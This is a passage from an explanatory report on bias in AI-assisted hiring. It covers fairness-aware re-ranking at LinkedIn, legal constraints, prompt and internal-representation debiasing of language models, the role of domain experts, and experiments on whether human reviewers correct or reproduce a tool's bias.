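A developer can also leave the model unchanged and reorder its results. The best-documented example is LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a rule that keeps each sex's share of the results close to its share of all the candidates who match the search. If a sex makes up a share p of those candidates, the first k places should include p × k people of that sex, rounded up or down.

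The program fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, its highest-scoring remaining candidate gets the next place. Otherwise, the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate whose group is below its maximum. If a search finds six men and four women, for example, then p, the group's share of the candidates found, is 0.4 for women.

| Place | By score | Minimum number of women so far | After re-ranking |
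|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 0.95 | 0 | Man, 0.95 |
| 2 | Man, 0.93 | 0 | Man, 0.93 |
| 3 | Man, 0.91 | 1 | Woman, 0.86 |
| 4 | Man, 0.88 | 1 | Man, 0.91 |
| 5 | Woman, 0.86 | 2 | Woman, 0.82 |
| 6 | Man, 0.84 | 2 | Man, 0.88 |
| 7 | Woman, 0.82 | 2 | Man, 0.84 |
| 8 | Man, 0.80 | 3 | Woman, 0.78 |
| 9 | Woman, 0.78 | 3 | Man, 0.80 |
| 10 | Woman, 0.75 | 4 | Woman, 0.75 |

The first five places now include two women instead of one. To meet a minimum, the rule never compares a man's score with a woman's, so it works even if the model underrates all women by the same amount. It can't help women whom the recruiter's search criteria excluded, because p counts only the candidates who match those criteria.

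In 2018, LinkedIn tested the rule for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom got re-ranked lists. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The underrepresented sex had on average about 77% of its expected share of the first 100 places before re-ranking and about 99% afterwards. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates answered positively changed significantly. The test didn't measure whom the recruiters hired. After the test, LinkedIn introduced the rule for all users.

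#### What LinkedIn does now

LinkedIn later changed its general approach. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023), Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues expect the model only to treat people equally, meaning that candidates with the same score should be equally qualified whatever their group. If 20 of 100 qualified candidates are women, such a model will not raise their share. The researchers leave that goal to product design, which can include re-ranking candidates or telling recruiters that their search returns few women.

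In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) checked LinkedIn's search results without the company's knowledge. They collected data on about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches. In the spring 2025 searches, which were modelled on real vacancies, women nearly always had a smaller share of the first 25 places than of the whole list. Their shortfall in the first 100 places was significantly larger than the average LinkedIn had reported in 2019. When the researchers repeated a search on later days, women were about 7 percentage points more likely than men to have dropped out of the first 25 or 50.

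The gap had almost disappeared by about the 75th place. Behzad and colleagues take this as a sign that LinkedIn still re-ranks by sex. This is weak evidence because a group's share has to approach its overall share towards the end of any list, and six of the eight most complete lists had fewer than 200 candidates. The researchers also used a cheaper version of the product with a narrower search and inferred sex mostly from first names. Still, their results suggest that LinkedIn's figures from 2018 no longer apply to the top of the list, where recruiters look first.

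### The legal problem with using group membership

In the ten-candidate example, a recruiter who contacts the first five people will contact a woman who scored 0.82 instead of a man who scored 0.88, because of their sex. An employer that did this to reduce disparate impact could face a claim of disparate treatment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids US employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It is less clear whether a search ranking counts as a test.

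Brookings reports that vendors try to avoid the conflict by using protected traits while they build a model but not when it scores applicants. This approach allows them to use penalties or remove inputs, but not to set separate cut-offs for different groups. Under LinkedIn's framework, developers should similarly look first for the cause of a gap and for remedies that need no demographic data, such as better training data, and use group membership only as a last resort.

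Even the permitted methods require data on who belongs to which group. Brookings notes that applicants may not want to tell an employer about a disability or their sexual orientation, even if the employer asks in order to prevent discrimination. Behzad and colleagues report that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members had stated their race or ethnicity. Developers will therefore find it hardest to correct bias against groups whose members have the most reason to hide that they belong.

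### Instructions and internal edits for language models

An employer that uses a language model usually can't retrain it, so the obvious remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Karvonen and Marks tested four such instructions, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. The instructions worked in simple tests but stopped working when the prompt described a real employer. For Mistral Small, an open model, adding that description raised the gap in interview rates from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates.

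GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no about candidates for jobs at Meta. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned in writing first, but gaps returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that last test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. They suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description of its culture caused the gaps, but deleting it made little difference.

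They then edited the models' internal numbers. With a separate set of invented examples, they calculated the average internal state for texts about white people and for texts about Black people. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, along which the model represents race. They did the same for sex. For each internal state v, the edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u measures how far the state lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the measurement averages 3 for one group and 1 for the other, the edit sets it to 2 for everyone. The program repeats this for every piece of text and in every layer of the model.

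In four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was the name of a college, although the examples used to find the direction contained no such clues. After the edit, two of the models lost 0.5 points or less on a general-knowledge test, while the two Gemma-3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7 points.

This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for any instruction, but it covers only two sexes and two racial groups, and most of the tests had no detailed job description. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by other researchers that removed only about half of the racial bias in two smaller models and generalised poorly to new prompts. The edit also requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that uses a closed model over the internet would depend on the developer to make the edit.

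Newer results make simple remedies look even less reliable. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 neutral CVs without names and made 4,000 versions that listed languages, hobbies and volunteering typical of four ethnic groups and both sexes in Singapore. The models could usually infer ethnicity and sex from these details, and they favoured versions that suggested the candidate was a Chinese or white man. Asking the models for an explanation may have increased the bias, although it had helped in one of Karvonen and Marks' tests.

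Even a perfect edit would only make a model treat otherwise identical applicants alike. In the earlier example of a model that adds points for a woman's name, more women than men had career gaps, and the impact ratio was 0.76. If the developer removed the effect of the name but not the effect of the career gaps, the ratio would fall to 0.69.

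## Does expert knowledge of the work help to build and correct a tool?

A developer can remove the insurer's penalty for career gaps or leave it in, but the model doesn't show whether people who took a break handle claims any worse. An experienced claims manager may know that everyone needs a month to learn the current rules, whether or not they took a break. An industrial psychologist, who studies how employers select and assess staff, would know how to test that belief. Both have domain expertise, which is different from skill in machine learning.

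Such experts can contribute in four ways. Each can remove one source of bias and introduce another.

| Contribution | Bias it can remove | Bias it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to predict | The model copies past recruiters' decisions | The label reflects the expert's own idea of a good employee |
| Choosing inputs | Proxies, and inputs that measure ability less well for one group | New requirements that one group meets less often |
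| Noticing what the data leave out | Missing or misleading information about applicants | Corrections that cover only the backgrounds the expert knows |
| Recognising a wrong result | Errors that standard tests miss | Exceptions for people the expert knows or prefers |

Developers tend to use experts to supply data more often than to help design the system. *(Re)Defining Expertise in Machine Learning Development* (2023) reviewed 96 machine-learning publications. In 25 of them, experts labelled data or were recorded as subjects, for example with sensors. In only 2 did an expert help decide what the system should do or how the algorithm should perform. The review covers machine learning in general, but if developers of hiring tools work the same way, they use experts mostly to label data, where the experts' own biases can do the most harm.

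### Deciding what to predict

Industrial psychologists begin with a job analysis, a study of what people in a job do and what they need to do it well. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, the analysis must define the work, the relevant knowledge, skills and abilities, and the outcome the selection procedure should predict. At the insurer, an analyst might watch claims handlers at work, interview them and ask supervisors how much each task matters. Suppose she finds that handlers spend half their time calming upset customers, but the company records only how many files they close.

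This finding can change the gap between groups. The insurer in the previous section combined a reasoning test, on which group B averaged half a standard deviation lower than group A, with a questionnaire on which the groups scored the same. Suppose the test correlates at 0.5 with closed files and 0.2 with customer satisfaction, and the questionnaire correlates at 0.1 with closed files and 0.4 with customer satisfaction. The impact ratios again assume that half of group A passes.

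| What the tool predicts | Best weights, test : questionnaire | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Closed files | 5 : 1 | 0.62 |
| Both, equally weighted | 7 : 5 | 0.68 |
| Customer satisfaction | 1 : 2 | 0.82 |

Each row uses the weights that best predict its outcome, so the developer has not given up any accuracy to help group B. But the analyst could equally have found that reasoning matters more than the records suggest, which would have widened the gap. A job analysis makes a gap easier to justify or challenge, but only sometimes makes it smaller.

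The next step is validation, which *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes as an argument about how an employer uses a score, not a fixed property of the score. The insurer would have to show that claims handlers need to reason well, that the test measures that kind of reasoning, that people with high scores later do the job better, and that this evidence supports the decision it bases on the score. The review recommends testing predictions against later performance instead of relying on agreement with recruiters, and checking whether errors differ between groups. If managers rate performance fairly, a model that copies biased recruiters should predict later performance less well than it predicts the recruiters' judgements. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, the field's professional body, recommended in 2023 that AI assessments face the same scrutiny as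 traditional ones.

HR staff at one multinational found a possible bias while collecting training data. *Hiring Algorithms* (Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2019) describes seven months of observation at the company, which it calls MultiCo. More than 10,000 people a year applied for about 100 graduate trainee positions there. MultiCo bought a tool that compared applicants' results in online games with those of top performers, and its HR managers chose 40 employees with high appraisal scores as the top performers. In a pilot, the company found that its assessors tended to choose extraverts, whereas the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. The HR managers concluded that the assessors were biased.

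They may have been right, but the same data could introduce errors into the tool through the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth described. If assessors had held introverts to a higher standard, many of the introverts they selected would be top performers even if extraversion had no effect on the work, and the model would wrongly score extraverts lower. An expert in selection might recognise the problem. With only 40 top performers, the difference could also be due to chance.

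### Choosing inputs

Experts can replace an input that works badly for one group. In an earlier example, each group had 1,000 applicants, 600 of them capable of doing the job. An insurer that interviewed only people with a prestigious degree found 400 of the capable applicants in group A and 100 in group B. Suppose experienced claims handlers write a one-hour exercise with three disputed claims, and 80% of the capable applicants in each group pass it. If the insurer uses the exercise instead of the degree, it finds 480 capable applicants in each group.

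The exercise could also create a gap between groups A and B. The people writing it might fill it with the insurer's own abbreviations without noticing, because they use them every day. If more people in group A have worked for the insurer or a close competitor, capable people from group B will then fail more often. Trying the exercise on people from outside the company would probably reveal the problem.

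Structured interviews apply the same idea. The interviewer asks every applicant the same job-related questions and scores the answers on a scale agreed in advance, which leaves less room for general impressions. *Decision Traces* (2026), a paper on combining data from several hiring systems, cites a 1998 analysis by Schmidt and Hunter in which structured interviews, reasoning tests and personality assessments predicted performance substantially better than unstructured methods. In 2022, Sackett and colleagues lowered many of these estimates after correcting for statistical artefacts.

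Such revisions can affect groups unequally. The previous section assumed a validity of 0.5 for the reasoning test and 0.3 for the questionnaire. When the insurer weighted them to predict performance as well as it could, the impact ratio was 0.67. If the test's true validity were also 0.3, the best weights would be equal and the ratio would be 0.72. A developer who took the older figure from a textbook would give too much weight to the test, which has the larger gap between groups. A specialist who follows the research would be more likely to check the figure.

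However, job-related inputs don't necessarily narrow gaps between groups, as reasoning tests show. The analyses by Schmidt and Hunter and by Sackett and colleagues measure how well methods predict performance, not whether groups pass at equal rates.

With a language model, the job advertisement and the prompt are also inputs, and HR staff usually write them. At MultiCo, HR staff challenged managers who rejected someone for a lack of "cultural fit" and asked for a reason. An HR specialist who distrusts this phrase might also delete it from an advertisement. Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that including it there can lower the scores that small language models give non-white candidates. MultiCo's HR team also considered the tool's scores for video interviews unreliable, so it had HR professionals assess the recordings on a standard form instead.

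### Noticing what the data leave out

The best experimental evidence that domain knowledge can correct a tool comes from research on patents. In *Machine learning and human capital complementarities*, Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal (2020) studied the search for prior art, meaning earlier documents that may show an invention isn't new. Machine-learning tools can search for older documents whose text resembles a patent application's claims, which define what the applicant wants to protect.

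Applicants write the claims themselves and, because they want the patent, may deliberately leave out relevant information. Choudhury and colleagues call missing information in the text given to the tool "input incompleteness". In an invented example, someone claims a "portable vessel for the thermal treatment of liquids". The tool finds patents about vessels and thermal treatment but misses the relevant one, which describes a travel kettle. Choudhury and colleagues call this a bias towards similar wording. Training the tool on more patents doesn't restore what the applicant left out, but a person who knows the field may think of kettles at once.

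In the experiment, people new to patents used a machine-learning tool to look for prior art. Some had access to the knowledge of expert patent examiners, which pointed them to key information the tool had missed. Only these participants could interpret the tool's suggestions correctly and make good use of them. Observational data on patent examination also supported the researchers' theory. When the input was incomplete, the tool could do worse than the older technology it was supposed to improve on.

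Choudhury and colleagues distinguish domain expertise from "vintage-specific skills", the skills needed to operate a particular generation of technology. People need these skills to use the tool properly, but they need domain expertise to correct for what the input lacks. By this reasoning, an employer can't make up for a lack of knowledge about the job by hiring better software engineers.

The study is about patents and similar wording, and it didn't measure unequal treatment of groups of people. But the same incentive exists in hiring, because applicants write their own CVs and want the job. Many now use a language model to match the wording of the advertisement, and Pagan and colleagues found that models which score cover letters give higher scores for this. A claims manager who reads such a letter may notice that it repeats every term in the advertisement but never mentions a claim the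 applicant has settled.

Other applicants have done the work but describe it in different words. Suppose the insurer's software searches for "subrogation", which means recovering a payout from whoever caused the damage. Among applicants with this experience, 60% of those in group A and 40% of those in group B use the term. The rest write something like "recovered costs from third parties".

| Search | Found in A | Found in B | Ratio |
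|---|---|---|---|
| "Subrogation" only | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| With an expert's synonyms, which cover three quarters of the other descriptions in both groups | 90% | 85% | 0.94 |
| With synonyms that cover three quarters of the other descriptions in group A only | 90% | 40% | 0.44 |

The last row could result if the expert knew only the expressions common at the companies where people from group A used to work. Her list would contain no errors and would help the software find more qualified people, but it would widen the gap. A language model recognises many synonyms without help, so this example applies mainly to older software.

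MultiCo's HR staff also noticed a repeat attempt that the scores didn't show. An applicant who had been rejected for a low score opened a second account with another email address and did much better. HR staff rejected him again because he had gained an unfair advantage. Another applicant told the researchers that two people with phones could photograph the figures in a memory game, although HR staff had said that the games were impossible to fake.

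### Recognising a wrong result

The novices in the patent experiment got their knowledge as advice, but experts who use a tool themselves may reject even correct suggestions. Allen and Choudhury (2022), in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, tested this with 154 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company. Given a request for help, the tool suggested which of about 7,000 sets of instructions would solve the problem. Its first suggestion was right about 90% of the time, but nobody told the workers this. In a four-hour session, each worker had four problems to solve by hand and four to solve with the tool. For most workers, the two sets contained the same problems with small changes.

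On average, workers solved about as many problems with the tool as without it. Workers with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool. Those with up to three years of experience did worse, and those with ten years or more did about the same. Both the newest and the most experienced workers often gave up on problems for which the tool had found the right instructions.

New workers and the most experienced workers seem to have given up on problems for different reasons. The problems that new workers gave up on took colleagues at their level about nine minutes longer than those they attempted, so they probably gave up because the problems were hard. The most experienced workers gave up on problems that were no harder than the ones they attempted. When workers attempted a problem with the tool, the more experienced ones were more likely to solve it. In interviews, some senior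 staff said they couldn't run the instructions "blindly" because one change might affect other systems. They also felt responsible if an automatic fix shut down an important server.

Allen and Choudhury conclude that experience increases both the ability to judge advice and the aversion to accepting it. Ability rises quickly and then levels off, while aversion is greatest among experts, so people with moderate experience gain the most. They suggest that experts would accept more advice if they understood the tool better or had more control over it. Allen and Choudhury could not assign years of experience at random, and they regard their analysis of the workers' reasons as exploratory. The study doesn't cover hiring or bias.

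Unlike IT workers, recruiters also do not find out quickly whether a solution worked. At MultiCo, the head of the analytics team presented results in which applicants with a 92% match had later failed to get an offer from the human assessors. An HR manager asked whether the tool worked at all, and the head of analytics asked whether the human assessment did. MultiCo had not hired these applicants, so neither could show whether the tool or the assessors were right.

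The recruiters did not all start using the algorithm at the same time, so some applicants went through hiring without it. One of them was the only person to get an offer for a sales programme in Spain, and the algorithm would have rejected him. He declined the offer, so MultiCo never learned whether he would have been good at the job.

Experts sometimes have better evidence than the tool. A sales manager at MultiCo was furious that he couldn't hire his own intern, who had scored 30% in the games. He had watched the intern work for months, which should be more informative than a game. But if the company let managers make exceptions for people they had worked with, former interns would get a second chance that other applicants lacked. Whether this favours a group depends on how the company chooses its interns.

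### Why developers exclude experts and bring them back

Developers have good reason to distrust experts, whose ratings are a common source of biased labels. Greater knowledge doesn't remove this bias. Allen and Choudhury cite a 2017 study of the US National Institutes of Health, in which Li found that expert evaluators were both better informed and more biased about research projects in their own areas.

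An expert can judge employees more accurately than a non-expert and still judge one group less accurately than another. Suppose 60% of the insurer's employees in each group do the job well. An experienced claims manager recognises 90% of the good performers in group A and 75% of those in group B. A manager from another department recognises 70% in each group. Neither manager rates any weak performer as good.

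| Who supplies the labels | Average label, A | Average label, B | Good performers missed, A | Good performers missed, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced claims manager | 0.54 | 0.45 | 10% | 25% |
| Manager from another department | 0.42 | 0.42 | 30% | 30% |

The experienced manager's labels are more accurate for both groups, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would choose them. But a model with access to a proxy for group membership would learn the gap between the groups in those labels, and a short ranked list could make it much larger. The insurer might remove some of the bias while keeping most of the knowledge by having experienced managers rate finished claims files without knowing who had handled them.

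In *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (2021), Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman describe two years of observing developers build a machine-learning system to support hiring at a large international organisation. The developers at first intended to get experts "out the loop", in line with a common claim that an algorithm can discover the truth in data and produce better insights than experts do. They could hardly have promised insights independent of the experts' views if they had relied on those views to build the system.

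But the system also had to be relevant to the people who hire. As developers and experts worked closely with the technology, both began to reflect on how they arrived at their own knowledge. The developers alternated between excluding and including the experts' knowledge, and the two groups eventually developed a practice that combined it with machine learning. Van den Broek and colleagues conclude that machine learning and expert knowledge depend on each other. They explain how people came to work this way, but they did not test whether the resulting system was fairer than one built without experts.

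Other fieldwork suggests that tools built without experts may fail. Mayer, Van Den Broek and colleagues (2023) reached this view in *Managing Collaborative Development of Artificial Intelligence* after comparing projects in consulting, hiring and radiology. VU Amsterdam's *Practical tips for AI development* describes a complex algorithm for matching candidates to jobs that failed because it didn't fit the way recruiters worked. A simpler tool that pointed out candidates recruiters had overlooked succeeded. Such a tool could reduce bias if recruiters overlook people from particular groups, but it could also keep suggesting the kinds of people they already favour. The university describes the tool as meeting a practical need but gives no figures on who the overlooked candidates were.

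### Missing evidence on groups

Very little research has directly measured whether involving domain experts makes a hiring tool's results more equal between groups. The ethnographers recorded how people built and used the tools, while the experiments measured success at finding prior art or solving IT problems. Cowgill and colleagues measured bias in the finished programs in their field experiment, but they recruited people for their machine-learning skill and offered them only technical expertise, not knowledge of what makes someone good at maths.

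## Do people who review a tool's recommendations correct its bias?

Suppose the insurer's tool recommends 50% of applicants from group A and 30% from group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. A recruiter reviews the recommendations. In 90% of cases she follows the tool, and in the rest she makes up her own mind, with a gap of 5 points in favour of group A. If the cases she decides herself are a random sample, the gap after her review is

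final gap = r × (tool's gap) + (1 − r) × (reviewer's gap)

If a recruiter follows the tool in 90% of cases, and the tool's gap between groups is 20 points while her own is 5, the final gap is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5, or 18.5 points. To cut it to 10 points, she would have to decide two thirds of the cases herself, and the tool would save her little time. A recruiter who followed the tool equally often but whose own gap was 30 points would widen the tool's gap from 20 points to 21.

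The result can be very different if the cases the recruiter decides herself are not a random sample. With 1,000 applicants in each group, she decides 200 of the 2,000 cases.

| Cases the recruiter decides herself | Advanced from A | Advanced from B | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 100 from each group, of whom she advances 45 from A and 40 from B | 495 | 310 | 18.5 points |
| 200 people from B whom the tool rejected, all of whom she advances | 500 | 500 | 0 |
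| 200 people from B whom the tool recommended, all of whom she rejects | 500 | 100 | 40 points |

Human review reduces bias in hiring decisions only if the reviewer is less biased than the tool or overrides the tool in the right cases. Many employers rely on such review. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without it.

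### Automation bias and selective agreement

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe it as mainly a problem of attention, known in aviation long before language models existed. Tiredness, a heavy workload, difficult tasks and screen design can all contribute. A reviewer's training and whether she has to answer for the outcome can also affect it. In the formula, automation bias pushes r towards 1, so the final gap approaches the tool's gap.

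Some people reject a tool's advice even when it is better than their own judgement, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Others accept recommendations that fit what they already believe and question the rest. Suppose a fair tool recommends 500 of the 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. A recruiter who prefers group A reverses one in ten of the tool's rejections in group A and one in ten of its recommendations in group B. She then advances 550 people from group A and 450 from group B. She agreed with the tool in 95% of cases but created a gap of 10 percentage points between the groups.

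### Professionals with a fair or a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human review of AI recommendations with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, 706 from human resources and 705 from banking (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

The applicants were 528 members of the public in the same two countries. They had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. They also played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well at each task. One type, the "generic" AI, used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality, although income could still have served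 as a proxy.

Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, with the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI. Those in human resources chose whom to hire for the adding task, and those in banking chose whom to lend to. Their pay depended partly on how well a chosen applicant did. The researchers told everyone who got the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

This warning made no measurable difference. The professionals followed the two AIs equally often and rated them equally fair. They didn't follow either one much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and her co-authors call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

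#### Effects on gender and nationality

Without AI, a woman had about a 54% chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical man. This preference came from the hiring decisions, as the bankers did not discriminate by gender. The study's coefficients imply that German professionals chose an Italian over an otherwise identical German about 44% of the time, and Italian professionals did so about 51% of the time. The bankers as a group showed no nationality bias either.

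With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but German professionals were still biased against Italians. A tool that ignores nationality does not stop its user from considering it. The EU Policy Lab's summary for the public, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias but does not mention that this bias was against men.

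The generic AI made professionals of both nationalities less likely to choose Italians. Its effect on gender bias is less clear. A conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, states that the bias against men turned into a bias against women. The full report describes a smaller bias against men overall, and a bias against women in the choices of male professionals. Both analyses combine hiring and lending decisions.

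The AI had little influence, but it could still change these results because the professionals' own preferences were also weak, and a small influence is enough to cancel a preference of 54 to 46.

#### Whether the overrides were good ones

The researchers knew how every applicant had performed, so they could check whether the professionals had good reasons to override the AI. The table shows the average result of the applicants the professionals chose, and of those they would have chosen by always following the AI.

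| | Hiring: correct sums | Lending: units repaid |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 59.1 | 109.1 |
| Generic AI, actual choices | 59.9 | 109.8 |
| Generic AI, always followed | 64.8 | 119.8 |
| Fair AI, actual choices | 59.9 | 107.2 |
| Fair AI, always followed | 61.2 | 114.9 |

On their own, the professionals did no better than chance, and neither AI improved their choices significantly. The rows for always following the AI probably overstate how well it performs, because the researchers had trained the models on the same 528 people. Still, these figures give no evidence that the professionals overrode the AI in the right cases.

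The experiment offers little support for selective agreement. People who said beforehand that they preferred men or Germans chose them more often, but this preference affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one. The AI that favoured men did influence men more than women, as selective agreement would predict. The report is inconsistent about nationality. It states in one passage that the AI favouring Germans influenced Italian professionals more, and in a later one that this AI influenced Germans more.

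The task was also artificial. Recruiters don't normally choose people to do five minutes of arithmetic, or see an applicant's income and nationality next to a grade for each. The professionals had no CV to read and little reason to trust their own expertise. The finding that people are as willing to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one may apply more widely, but the 55% figure probably doesn't.

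### Equally qualified candidates and a biased tool

Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and Caliskan found that people agreed with AI much more closely. They recruited 528 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for online studies; the participants were not professional recruiters. Each saw a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified: two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him. Each remaining selection therefore included either two white men and one of the other qualified candidates, or one white man and both of the others.

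In the first of four scenarios, participants saw no AI recommendations. In the others, they saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The severely biased AI recommended either only white candidates or only non-white candidates. The moderately biased AI either matched or reversed the bias that the researchers had measured in three embedding models. The jobs included eight high-status ones, such as nurse practitioner, and eight low-status ones, such as housekeeper.

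After exclusions, 1,526 scenarios remained. The table shows how often the AI favoured white candidates and the estimated chance that participants did.

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
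| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants' choices were about as biased as the recommendations of a moderately biased AI, but slightly less biased than those of a severely biased one. The formula would give the 90% figure for high-status jobs if people followed the AI in about 81% of scenarios and split the rest evenly. For low-status jobs, the equivalent share is about 71%.

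The recommendations influenced even participants who called them unimportant. When a severely biased AI followed common stereotypes, favouring white candidates for high-status jobs and non-white candidates for low-status jobs, these participants changed their choices by only 4 percentage points on average. When the bias was reversed, they changed them by 49 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice a bias more easily when it matches a familiar stereotype. People resisted the stereotypical recommendations more, which does not fit the idea that they selectively follow recommendations that match stereotypes.

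The experiment made it easy to go along with the AI because the four serious candidates were equally good. Nobody had to accept a weaker person, and using the AI's recommendation to break a tie was not unreasonable. The results show how a tool's bias can decide between close candidates, but not that people would reject someone clearly better on a tool's recommendation. Each participant also saw only one set of biased recommendations of each strength, too few to reveal a moderate bias. A recruiter who sees hundreds and looks for a pattern might detect one.

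This probably explains part of the difference from the Joint Research Centre's experiment. In that experiment, the researchers first asked the professionals which characteristics they preferred, and the two applicants usually differed in several of them. The professionals could therefore choose based on their own preferences, while Wilson and colleagues' participants had few grounds for choosing except the recommendation and the candidates' race.

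#### Taking an implicit-association test first

The study also tested a possible remedy, an implicit-association test, which participants took either before or after they screened the CVs. The test measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories, in this case racial groups and high or low status. Some employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

Those who took it first made less stereotypical choices. They favoured Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs about 13 percentage points more often than those who took it afterwards, and Asian candidates for low-status jobs about 13 points less often. The University of Washington, where three of the four researchers work, announced that "bias dropped 13%".

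That claim is stronger than the evidence supports. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect on the overall relationship between job status and choices, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The estimates also combine scenarios with and without biased recommendations, so they don't show that the test helped anyone resist a biased tool. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices. If the effect is real, a reminder of common stereotypes might work as well as the test.

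### The type of model

In both experiments, researchers controlled how biased the AI was. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) asked whether people also respond differently to different types of model. They rebuilt the *Bias in Bios* collection of biographies and trained two classifiers on it, a simple word-counting model and a neural network.

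In August and September 2019, crowd workers in the United States saw eight biographies at a time, four from each of two easily confused occupations, such as surgeon and physician. Two of each four were women. The workers had to pick the four people in one occupation, such as the surgeons, either alone or with recommendations from one of the classifiers. Another group got random recommendations. The screen looked the same each time, and the workers did not know which model made the recommendations.

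The table shows the share of women correctly picked minus the share of men correctly picked, in percentage points. Positive numbers favour women, and an asterisk marks a gap significantly different from zero. Attorneys and professors had no significant gaps.

| | People alone | Neural network alone | People with neural network | Word counts alone | People with word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
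| Paralegals | +9* | +11* | +3 | +23* | +15* |
| Teachers | +10* | +3 | +2 | +4 | +7 |
| Surgeons | −6 | −7* | −3 | −16* | −16* |
| Physicians | −2 | +9* | 0 | +5 | +6 |

People who reviewed the word-counting model's recommendations reproduced its full bias against female surgeons. When people reviewed the neural network's recommendations, their choices showed no significant gender gap in any occupation. Peng and colleagues describe the neural network as unbiased, but their figures show significant gaps in its recommendations for three occupations, so people must not have reproduced all of its bias.

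For paralegals, the joint gap of 3 points is smaller than both the people's gap of 9 and the network's gap of 11. The formula can't produce this, because an average always lies between the two numbers. People may have overridden the network mostly when that made the result more equal. Chance could also explain the smaller gap, since Peng and colleagues tested whether each gap differed from zero, not whether the network had reduced it. With random recommendations, the gap for teachers fell from 10 points to 3, but there was a significant gap of 13 points against female surgeons, and random advice has no obvious reason to cause either result.

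There is stronger evidence that people treated the models differently. They followed the word-counting model's wrong recommendations in 70 to 81% of cases, depending on the occupation, and the neural network's in 50 to 66%, about the same as for random ones. Peng and colleagues suspect that people found the logic of word counts easier to grasp, although participants saw only the recommendations, without explanation. People working alone had agreed with both models about equally often, so the difference doesn't seem to be due to one model being closer to human judgement.

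People helped by the word-counting model correctly picked 66 to 75% of the members of an occupation, compared with 61 to 70% with the neural network and 52 to 61% alone. An employer that judged the two combinations of person and model only by accuracy would therefore have chosen the more biased one. Both models are far simpler than current language models, so the study is more useful as evidence that the final bias depends on the combination of person and tool than as a guide to which tool to buy.

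### More accurate tools and less attention

A recruiter can catch a tool's mistakes only if she looks for them, and she has less reason to look when the tool makes few. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, the economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua describes this with a model. In simplified form, a recruiter gains 1 for a correct decision, and checking an application costs her C but always reveals the right answer. Following the AI costs nothing and is right with probability p. She checks only if

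1 − C > p

If C is 0.2, she checks an AI that is right 75% of the time, because 1 − C is 0.8, which is more than 0.75. All her decisions are then correct. She doesn't check an AI that is right 85% of the time, so 15% of her decisions are wrong. The better AI leads to worse decisions, though a perfect one would not. In reality, checking doesn't always reveal the right answer, which makes the effect smaller.

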